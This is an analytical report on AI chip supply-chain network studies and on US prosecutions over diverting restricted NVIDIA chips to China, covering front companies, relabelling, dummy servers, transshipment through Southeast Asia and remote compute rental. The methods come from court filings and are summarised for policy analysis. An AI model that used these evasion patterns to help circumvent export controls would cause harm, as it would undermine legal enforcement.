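A market with one seller has an HHI of 1, and a market with ten equal sellers has an HHI of 0.1. The reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI.

The HHI shows how much of a market the largest firms hold, which may be unrelated to where chips are diverted. If M sends 98% of its chips to H and 2% to R, the HHI of its direct sales is 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.96, close to the value of 1 for a single customer. Yet all of the diverted chips are among the 2% sent to R.

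### What a large public map shows

Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain is large enough to try these measures on the real industry. For each of their 36 starting organisations, they ran Google searches for every month since November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "deal" and "licensing". They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who was related to whom, how, and in which direction. They merged different names for the same organisation and dropped those that rarely appeared, which left 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges, each representing one type of relationship between two parties in one month.

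The broader of the two rankings includes investment, ownership and partnerships. In it, Google had the most ties and the highest betweenness, OpenAI had the highest PageRank, and NVIDIA could reach the most organisations within two steps (1,817). The other ranking covers only the provision of goods and services, which is closer to what a reseller or cloud firm does. The table shows a selection from this second ranking.

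| | Ties | PageRank | Betweenness | Organisations reached within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 0.0274 | 0.0722 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 0.0279 | 0.0509 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 0.0333 | 0.0418 | 852 |
| NVIDIA | 275 | 0.0111 | 0.0483 | 1,017 |
| Amazon | 198 | 0.0102 | 0.0273 | 1,018 |
| Together AI | 78 | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 877 |
| DeepSeek | 67 | 0.0073 | 0.0095 | 611 |

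NVIDIA is second by PageRank in the broader ranking but eighth of the fifteen companies in the full supply-only ranking. The ten-party example suggests that this is because, when the arrows point downstream, PageRank is higher for companies that receive a lot, and NVIDIA mainly supplies.

Together AI has less than a fifth as many ties as Google but reaches 86% as many organisations within two steps, presumably because some of its customers are hubs and the count includes all of their customers. The two-step count is therefore useful for spotting a small company whose failure might affect many others. But it is crude, because a single sale to Google adds hundreds of organisations to the total, whether or not Google passes on anything it bought.

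SpringRank produces a very different list. Among actors with at least 50 supply links, the six furthest upstream are TSMC, Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom. US federal agencies, the US military and Uber are near the bottom. TSMC's position at the top makes sense because it makes other companies' chips. But Crusoe, a neocloud, also ranks above NVIDIA, even though it has to get the chips it rents out from another company. This is probably because SpringRank works with averages. If nearly all of Crusoe's reported relationships are sales to large AI companies, it will score higher than NVIDIA, whose record probably contains more purchases.

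Cen and colleagues also divided the network into communities, and about 55% of all edges cross from one community to another. In the part of the network that concerns computing, NVIDIA has 165 contacts outside its own community, while AMD, the next highest, has 48. Members of a community are not necessarily allies. One community contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the United States. Regulation counts as a relationship in this network, so an export ban can put a government and its target in the same community.

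### How concentrated is the network?

Computing is the most concentrated part of the map. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) among its 740 companies is 0.054, which means the relationships are as concentrated as if about 18 companies had equal shares of them (1/HHI = 18.4). The equivalent figure is 27.6 for AI models and 51.0 for the whole network.

These numbers use shares of reported relationships, and Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration. Synergy's cloud market shares for the third quarter of 2026 allow a rough comparison. Amazon's 26%, Microsoft's 19% and Google's 16% together contribute about 0.13 to the HHI. The other firms each have 4% or less and together add at most about 0.015. This concentration is equivalent to about seven firms of equal size. Cloud services and AI computing are different markets, so this figure doesn't correct the 18.4,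 but it suggests that counting relationships understates the industry's concentration.

The paper also concludes that concentration is rising, but its evidence is mixed. The share of relationships held by the top 10% of actors has increased, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. But the paper also describes 1/HHI as trending upwards, and a higher 1/HHI means *less* concentration. This may be an error in the text, but all three measures can also rise together if the largest companies become more equal to each other while a growing number of small ones fall further behind. It would be unwise to rely on the trend without checking the data.

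### Testing the rankings

All fifteen companies in both main rankings were among the 36 starting organisations. This is a big problem for anyone using the tables to find out who matters most, because each starting organisation got its own searches every month for four years, while any other company appeared only if it came up in the results for one of them. Snowflake, a data-storage company on the starting list, has a higher betweenness than Amazon in the broader ranking. Oracle, which was not on the list, is missing from the top fifteen, although it is one of the five largest cloud firms in the world.

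This objection applies less to some findings than to others. None of SpringRank's top six was a starting organisation, so their positions cannot be a direct result of having their own searches, and nobody doubts that Google and NVIDIA are important. The order of the lower-ranked organisations is much less certain. A good test would be to rerun the searches with the largest server makers and distributors as the starting list, which the system is designed to allow, and see which organisations change rank.

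The edges count reports of relationships and do not measure the size of those relationships. Between Microsoft and OpenAI, investment is recorded in all 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39, so this pair alone accounts for at least 134 edges. A supply contract worth billions of dollars counts once if journalists cover it in only one month.

Most of the evidence is also thin. About 80% of the edges depend on a single document. Before repeats were merged, about 45% of the extracted relationships came from Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, the three sites that the researchers chose to search separately. The search and the language model both worked in English, and the searches ran as if from San Francisco, which made them less suited to covering the chip trade in Shenzhen.

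Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status, a completed investment marked as proposed. This suggests that the relationships in the dataset are mostly accurate, although with a sample this small the true error rate could be somewhat above 10%. The check does not test how many relationships are missing.

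The check also did not cover the direction of the arrows, which PageRank, SpringRank and directed betweenness all depend on. The paper defines an arrow as running from supplier to recipient, but one of its printed examples has an arrow from SK Group to NVIDIA because SK hynix, a memory maker in that group, uses NVIDIA's software. The dataset classes this as a "one-sided dependency". The broader ranking includes that category and the table above does not, which is one reason to prefer the table's supply-only figures.

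An intermediary can also disappear from the network because of how journalists describe a deal. One arrow in the dataset runs directly from OpenAI to ByteDance, with a note that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The arrow leaves out Microsoft, the intermediary. Similarly, in the ten-party network, if a newspaper reports that M's chips have turned up at x and a researcher draws an arrow from M to x, the shortest route between them no longer passes through anyone. T's betweenness falls from 4 to 3 and R's from 3 to 2, so the people responsible for the diversion look less important after a report exposes it.

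### Semiconductor firms from 2015 to 2025

Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, used a different source, the companies' own websites. They started with 21,245 semiconductor companies from a business database and collected archived copies of their web pages from 2015 to 2025. They used a language model to extract supply, partnership and ownership links from these pages, which gave a network of just over 1,300 companies. Every company except TSMC went through the same procedure, but the database favours larger firms.

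NVIDIA's betweenness rose steeply, particularly from 2022, when ChatGPT came out. TSMC's has risen since 2020, while Intel's and ARM's have fallen. These trends come from data that does not depend on a list of AI developers, and they support the view that NVIDIA and TSMC have become more central. But the result for TSMC is weaker than it looks, because its score comes partly from a source the researchers did not use for any other organization. A technical fault had left TSMC out of the web archive, so they collected its press releases and news pages separately.

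Köse and colleagues also found that average betweenness fell in most regions during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, when bottlenecks were stopping car factories. This is a reason for caution in using betweenness to measure bottlenecks. They had no firm explanation for the fall, but suggest that the shortage may have broken up established hierarchies, or that companies changed how they reported their relationships. Betweenness also takes no account of capacity, so a supplier with nothing to sell can still lie on as many routes as before.

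The network also shows a collapse in links between Chinese and American companies in 2024 and 2025. The researchers attribute this to trade restrictions, which is plausible. But a company that still had a customer in the other country might well have removed the customer's name from its website, and the data can't distinguish relationships that ended from those that were no longer disclosed.

### How much is missing?

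Köse and colleagues report more about the errors and gaps in their data than most studies do. They checked the language model against human readers and found that 88% of the web pages it flagged did mention a business relationship, but it flagged only 70% of the pages that did. The data also leave out relationships that a company never mentions on its website.

They also compared their supply links with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the companies that appear in both, their network has 1,692 supply links and S&P's has 3,031, but only 380 of these links overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and counting how many tagged fish turn up in the next catch. The same method gives an estimate of 1,692 × 3,031 ÷ 380, or about 13,500 supply links between these companies. On that estimate, the two sources together contain only about a third of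 the links.

This figure is very rough. The method assumes that the two sources find links independently, but both are more likely to pick up a well-publicised deal, so the true total could be higher. Errors in matching company names would make the true total lower than the estimate. Tax records, which are much more complete, also suggest that public sources miss many links. Köse and colleagues cite studies in which a company has 30 to 50 trading links on average, while their own network has about four per company. Those studies cover whole economies rather than a single industry, so missing links explain only part of the difference. They also found that around 55% of links changed from one year to the next, so even a complete map would soon be out of date.

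Missing links affect some intermediaries more than others. If the sale from R to T were missing from the ten-party network, H's betweenness would stay at 4, while R's would fall from 3 to 0 and T's from 4 to 0. A whole chain appears in the data only if every link in it is recorded. If each link had a 70% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the full route from M through R and T to x would appear only about 34% of the time.

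Even that is optimistic, because it treats the gaps as accidental. Legitimate cloud firms publish their customers' names as advertising, but a careful broker of restricted chips has good reason to keep its visible ties to a minimum and to use a new company when an old one attracts attention. Changing names hides a broker's importance well. If T sells to x under one name and to y under another, each name has a betweenness of 2, and neither looks as important as H. Cen and colleagues merged 15,406 names into about 9,700 organisations, but they were looking for variants such as DeepMind and Google, not for companies that were trying to hide their links.

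Cleaning the data can make this worse. The filtered network leaves out any organisation that appears in fewer than three rows, which removes more than half of the 9,700. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes by the language model, but the model read each document twice, so a company with one relationship in one article would normally produce two rows and be dropped. In the example, x and y would disappear if they had been mentioned only once, and T's betweenness would then be 0.

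### Would a known smuggler show up?

The published rankings contain model developers, chip makers, cloud firms, investors, large corporate customers and governments, but no shell companies or freight forwarders. The full dataset, which is public and can be searched by name, could still include known diverters, but it probably contains few. The searches used words that describe ordinary business deals, not "smuggling", "indictment" or "export licence". The filtered network also excludes individual people, who make up many of those involved in this trade.

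A company that became known through a prosecution might enter the dataset because of that prosecution. If a news story about NVIDIA mentioned that the US government had charged a distributor, the language model would probably record this as a dispute or as regulation, and the rankings leave out both categories. They also count only relationships that the model classed as established, which may exclude an alleged sale. The dataset could therefore include a company as a defendant but not as a supplier.

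Finding such a company there would prove little about the method, because it would be there only after investigators had caught it. A fairer test would be to take companies that were later charged and check, using only documents from before the charges became public, whether their positions in the network stood out.

### What a regulator can use a ranking for

A regulator that wants to know which companies' rules affect the most users can get a reasonable first answer from public data. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and OpenAI would be on any such list, and the two-step count adds some less obvious names, such as Together AI. The same data is a reasonable starting point for planning for failures, but a regulator would also need to know how much capacity each company has and whether its customers could move elsewhere.

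Private records are the useful starting point for finding diversion. A regulator can ask M for its customers and find R, then ask R for its sales and find T. Each answer adds an arrow missing from news reports, along with quantities and dates. Once the barred buyers are known, the count of routes to x and y becomes meaningful. A sudden rise in orders from a company with no public customers would be a better reason to ask than its betweenness. The main difficulty is that R may lie, or may be in a country where the regulator has no power to ask. Trade records can fill some of these gaps because they list shipments by companies that nobody has written about. The research organisation C4ADS has used such records to follow restricted chips.

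## How do resellers and brokers divert restricted chips?

Court papers describe intermediaries that rarely appear in public maps of the industry. In the main US prosecutions of 2025 and 2026, a company buys NVIDIA chips from an ordinary seller and names an end user who could receive them without an export licence. The chips then change hands, or their labels or paperwork are altered, and someone ships them to mainland China or Hong Kong. Most of the detail comes from indictments and criminal complaints, which contain prosecutors' allegations, though guilty pleas have confirmed parts of two of the cases.

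### The common pattern

The first sale usually looks lawful. A manufacturer needs no export licence to sell chips to a company in Texas for use in the United States. Until a November 2026 rule, most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could also get advanced chips from the United States without one. The seller may still ask who will use the chips, and in the cases below the buyer allegedly gave a false answer.

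After delivery, the goods typically go to a warehouse or freight company, where someone repackages or relabels them. Nobody applies for the licence needed to send them on to China. The manufacturer's records show a buyer in Houston or Bangkok and the freight company's records show a crate of computer parts, so neither shows a customer in Shenzhen.

Payments flow in the opposite direction from the chips and can reveal more than the shipping papers. Hao Global, a Texas company that bought many millions of dollars' worth of chips, "had virtually no assets or resources", the local US attorney said at a news conference (KEDT, 2025). It paid with more than $50 million in transfers from China.

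### Who takes part, and why

A large scheme needs several kinds of intermediary. The charges in the Super Micro case describe employees of a server maker who get orders approved, a company that poses as the end user, brokers who know customers in China, and a shipping firm that repackages the goods. In a small scheme, one person may do several of these jobs. Some companies along the route may not know that the goods are being diverted.

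The incentive is the price Chinese buyers will pay for chips they cannot easily get. In a draft message quoted in another case, one defendant allegedly described profits of millions of dollars per order. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors grey-market chip sales, said that export controls have created an artificial scarcity and "the money is just too good" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). An employee of the original seller may also benefit from the extra sales, even without a share of the smuggler's profit.

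Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, believes many smugglers are opportunists. He told The Wire China that some may run a legitimate trading company until they notice how profitable it is to resell GPUs.

Conspiring to break the export-control law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

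### The main US cases

The sums in the table are not directly comparable because some include attempted exports and one is the value of everything the alleged front company bought.

| Case | Period | Sum or quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160m of chips exported or nearly exported | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty and had no trial date as of June 2026 |
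| Janford Realtor, Tampa | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 chips allegedly exported; agents stopped two more exports | Prosecutors announced charges against four people in November 2025 |
| Super Micro and OBON, New York | October 2023 to December 2025 | About $2.5bn of servers bought; at least $510m allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea and one fugitive as of December 2026 |
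| Earthmade, Los Angeles | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300m of servers allegedly exported | Prosecutors charged the owner, and agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 |

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The US attorney called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

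The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in both China and the United States. The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each) and totaled $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The chips reached Hong Kong through Singapore.

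A second order covered 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, this time supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first part in Atlanta in February 2025. Later shipments allegedly went through warehouses around New York, where workers replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand.

In May 2025, after a tip-off, BIS removed pallets of chips from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. Someone linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered $1 million for the chips' return, unaware that they were negotiating with an undercover agent. Prosecutors say that one defendant, Fanyue Gong, ran the relabelling and that another, Benlin Yuan, organised an inspection of the goods before the ransom was paid. Both have pleaded not guilty.

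On the day the Justice Department announced the charges against them, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that White House records might help prove one man's innocence, and Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand them over, as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports. He then withdrew the demand in an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors argue that nobody had a licence for these exports when they took place, whatever the president allowed later.

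According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the defendants in a Tampa case used Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal, as a front to buy GPUs. The indictment alleges that 400 older A100 chips went to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and the other of 50 H200 chips. More than $3.89 million allegedly came from China to pay for the scheme.

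Brian Raymond, one of the four defendants, allegedly supplied some of the chips. The indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell NVIDIA products (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). If the charge is true, buying through an authorised distributor did not prevent diversion in this case.

**Super Micro and OBON.** The largest case concerns a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) does not name the manufacturer or the buyer, which press reports identify as Super Micro and OBON, a Bangkok company. Neither Super Micro nor NVIDIA is a defendant.

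Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, allegedly told OBON's executives what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, then on to OBON in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China, while false documents convinced Super Micro's compliance staff that OBON was the end user.

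OBON bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The most specific figure the Justice Department gives for servers sent to China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The department does not say how much of the remainder reached China, though reports of the case often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, after the real machines had allegedly left for China. Some of the dummies were allegedly on display again in December, when the Commerce Department sent an inspector.

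Willy Sun, a broker whom the indictment calls a "fixer", has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Super Micro had ended his contract earlier in the year. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November 2026 and reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

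Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

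In one order described in the indictment, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice then emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

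### An order that failed

Sellers have also stopped suspicious orders. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, supposedly acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. He certified that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million towards the price, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (March 2026).

The seller became suspicious when English asked it to add two partners to an email thread. One partner's company was based in China, and nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chip manufacturer then could not verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company. Prosecutors charged all three men with conspiracy in March 2026.

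The seller turned down a very large order, which is good evidence that checks can work. But the alleged conspirators were careless and had no one inside the server maker to vouch for them. In the Super Micro case, the people seeking approval for the orders allegedly included one of the company's founders.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore has pursued a similar case as fraud. In early 2025 police arrested several people accused of misleading suppliers about who would use servers made by Dell and Super Micro. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the law minister said at the time he did not know whether they had stayed there. He also said that Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip and was not enforcing US export rules (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). A country with no matching export control can still bring fraud charges,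 because lying to a supplier can be a crime wherever the chips end up.

EconoTimes reports that in August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with newer B300 chips. 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that prosecutors in Taiwan have also detained an NVIDIA employee for questioning in a smuggling investigation.

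### What public records reveal

Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators have found. C4ADS (2026) looked for others in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records.

C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. In Chinese government records, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry, according to C4ADS. It also used corporate records on the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

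These figures are much smaller than those in the court cases. Earthmade's alleged exports alone were worth more than 22 times as much as the 50 shipments. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. The count would miss GPUs that a smuggler described as ordinary computer parts. The procurement records also cover only about six months, and universities are just one group of buyers.

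The totals are lower bounds only if C4ADS identified the goods correctly. A trader could, for example, have entered the wrong model number on a customs form. An error like that might remove a shipment or two from the list, but it would barely change the general picture, because the omissions are probably far larger.

### How many chips are in $300 million?

The one detailed order in the Earthmade charges allows a rough conversion of the dollar total into chips. In that order, 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. At that price, the $300 million total would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

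This calculation assumes that every server cost the same and that the $300 million is what Earthmade paid. If it is instead what Earthmade's customers paid, including a 50% mark-up, the number falls to about 5,700 chips. Lui also allegedly exported servers with the older A100, which were probably cheaper, so the true number could be higher than 8,500.

Prices in the other cases are similar enough to make the estimate believable. The Earthmade order comes to about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Chinese institutions in the C4ADS records paid about $30,000 per chip. Hsu's first order from Lenovo cost about $22,500 per chip, but he was buying baseboards without the rest of the server. Even at Hsu's price, $300 million would buy only about 13,000 chips. If the allegation is true, a figure between 5,000 and 15,000 is therefore reasonable.

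### How many chips have been smuggled in total?

Nobody has published a count of all the smuggled chips. The figure that US officials have come closest to endorsing is 115,000, which was originally the number of restricted NVIDIA processors that dozens of data centres under construction in western China could house. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites unnamed Bloomberg sources who say officials now believe China has already smuggled at least that many. The data centres' capacity doesn't show how many chips arrived, and the officials' own evidence is not public.

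The court cases allow a rough check of the 115,000-chip figure. At the Earthmade price, that many chips would cost about $4 billion. Hao Global's $160 million, Earthmade's $300 million and the $510 million that prosecutors specify in the Super Micro case add up to $970 million, about a quarter of that cost. If all of OBON's $2.5 billion in servers went to China, instead of only the $510 million specified, the total would be nearly $3 billion, or about three quarters.

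So either much of OBON's hardware did not go to China, prosecutors have found most of the smuggling, or the true total is well above 115,000. It seems unlikely that prosecutors have found most of it, since Grunewald thinks there are many opportunistic smugglers and the C4ADS records contain dozens of other shipments. All of these sums are uncertain, though, because Hao Global's sum includes chips that never left the United States, and newer chips cost more than the H100s in the Earthmade order.

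The effect on AI development also depends on where the chips go. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hao Global's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips needed to develop the most advanced models. But he thought a few thousand chips could be useful to research institutions or military users running simulations on smaller clusters. On this view, 115,000 chips scattered among many buyers would matter less for training a leading model than the same number in one place, but they could still help a lot of military laboratories.

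### Licensed sales to China

Chinese companies can also get advanced chips legally. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese companies, nearly eight times the officials' figure for smuggled chips. The approval figure comes from licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which the news aggregator Head Topics relayed in *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

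However, approved chips may not be delivered, because the buyer may order fewer than the licence allows or the sale may never happen. NVIDIA had earned nothing from its first H200 licence when it published its 2026 annual report, and the committee's figure does not show how many chips had arrived by May. It would therefore be wrong to add the 900,000 to an estimate of smuggled chips as if both were already running in Chinese data centres.

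Legal sales and smuggling also supply different chips to different customers. The H200 belongs to NVIDIA's previous generation, while the servers in the Taiwanese case contained newer B300 chips. Legal sales may reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but they do little for a buyer who wants the newest hardware or could not pass the licence checks. The Wire China reports that early in 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained a model on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. If smugglers concentrate on Blackwell chips in future, the smuggled share of China's total chip supply will be a poor measure of how much smuggling matters.

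### Did NVIDIA miss the warning signs?

US officials told Bloomberg that NVIDIA should have been suspicious of OBON. Engadget reports that OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run all the servers it bought, which it did not have. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres in total, so a project that size would have been hard to hide. Daniel Remler, who used to head AI policy at the State Department, says he never got a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could need so many chips if none were serving customers in China.

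NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company argues that start-ups can use servers to raise money for data centres, so buying hardware before having somewhere to put it may make business sense. It also says it follows the law as it stands, and nobody has accused it of helping smugglers.

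The financing argument is fair for a modest first order but less convincing for $2.5 billion of servers bought over two years, because chips in a warehouse lose value as newer models appear. Still, the officials have the advantage of hindsight. NVIDIA might have seen individual orders from Super Micro without knowing how little space OBON had, and it is unclear from public reports what NVIDIA knew at the time.

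Grunewald puts more of the responsibility on the companies that sell the servers. He says a server maker can still sell to a false end user even if NVIDIA checks its own customers perfectly, and he asks whether Lenovo should have looked harder at Hao Global. Lenovo says that Hsu lied to it about his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Still, an order for $160 million worth of chips from a company with almost no assets seems to have warranted closer checks.

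NVIDIA can sometimes check on a server maker's customers. The $170 million order fell through after NVIDIA tried to verify the supposed Thai user itself. In late 2024, according to Gao and Hawkins, NVIDIA reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. The dummy servers in the OBON warehouse show how such a check can fail, particularly if the people who arranged the sale know about it in advance.

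NVIDIA told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because NVIDIA refuses to repair or support them, and that the Chinese military has more than enough domestic chips. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that after Lui's arrest, NVIDIA called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. The lack of support probably does lower the value of smuggled servers, but not by enough to deter buyers if prosecutors are right that customers in China bought $510 million worth in a few weeks.

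## How does rented compute reach buyers who cannot buy the chips?

Companies that US rules bar from buying advanced chips can rent time on them in another country. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and engineers in China log in over the internet. Until November 2026, lawyers and cloud firms generally treated this remote access as legal. The rental contracts can be very large. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, recorded $13.3 billion in contracts over two years, several times the sum involved in any of the smuggling prosecutions.

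To train a model on rented chips, the customer's engineers copy their code and data to the machines and start a job that may run for weeks. When it finishes, they download the model's parameters, which fit on a few hard drives even when the model is very large. The model can then run elsewhere on weaker chips. According to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to answer users' requests, but most still prefer NVIDIA's for training.

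Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so work such as customising a model on a Chinese client's records has to be done in China rather than at a data centre in Malaysia.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

In January 2009, long before anyone restricted AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that renting out computing capacity is not exporting, because nothing is shipped to the user. BIS was answering five questions about cloud computing, including whether a provider had to ask about its users' nationality. Providers did not have to ask, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that quotes the opinion. BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

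This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI chips. A chip is valuable for the calculations it does, so during the lease, someone who rents one gets most of what a buyer gets.

When BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, it wrote that it was "concerned regarding the potential for China to use IaaS solutions" (infrastructure as a service, the industry's name for rented computing) and was still considering a response. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* quotes this passage and interprets it as an admission that the rules did not yet cover rental.

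The Biden administration tried to restrict such rentals in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on advanced chips. The rule also put export controls on the parameters of certain advanced models. It presumed that some rentals to Chinese customers would lead to an unlicensed export of those parameters, because the finished model would go to China even though the chips stayed where they were. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

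Direct controls on large-scale rental took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered a data centre's main user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this claim retroactive and says it may surprise many companies in the region. BIS had previously backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale points out that BIS apparently believed at the time that it needed a new law.

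The table shows how the main arrangements stood before the November rule.

| Arrangement | Position before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A seller ships advanced chips to a company in China | Needed a licence |
| A Chinese company buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | Needed a licence, because the owner's headquarters are in China |
| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents a small share of them to a Chinese company | Generally regarded as lawful |
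| A Malaysian company buys chips and rents most of them to a Chinese company | Disputed: BIS says the seller needed a licence |

### Where the end user's name can drop out

Suppose a Malaysian company owns the servers, a second company runs the building, and a Singapore company signs the lease for its Chinese parent. The server maker's records show a Malaysian buyer. The building's operator knows how much electricity the servers use but may not know what they are used for. The lease names a Singapore company, so anyone checking for a Chinese customer has to find out who owns the tenant as well as where it is based.

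Using a local subsidiary isn't suspicious in itself, since multinationals routinely sign contracts that way. But a check on ownership can still miss the end user. The parent may rent the capacity out again through its own cloud business. Or an independent Singapore company might rent the chips and train a model to order for a Chinese client, so nobody in China needs to log in. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

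Even a cloud company's internal records may not identify who uses its computing power. Reuters reviewed records of 110 contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, but the records did not identify the end users or show whether Chinese firms had used the computing power remotely, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*.

### How Megaspeed grew

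Megaspeed began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* links the gaming business to the Chinese state. The Singapore firm was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023, and that November a newly created company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. NVIDIA made Megaspeed an official cloud partner the same month, according to a letter on Megaspeed's website cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

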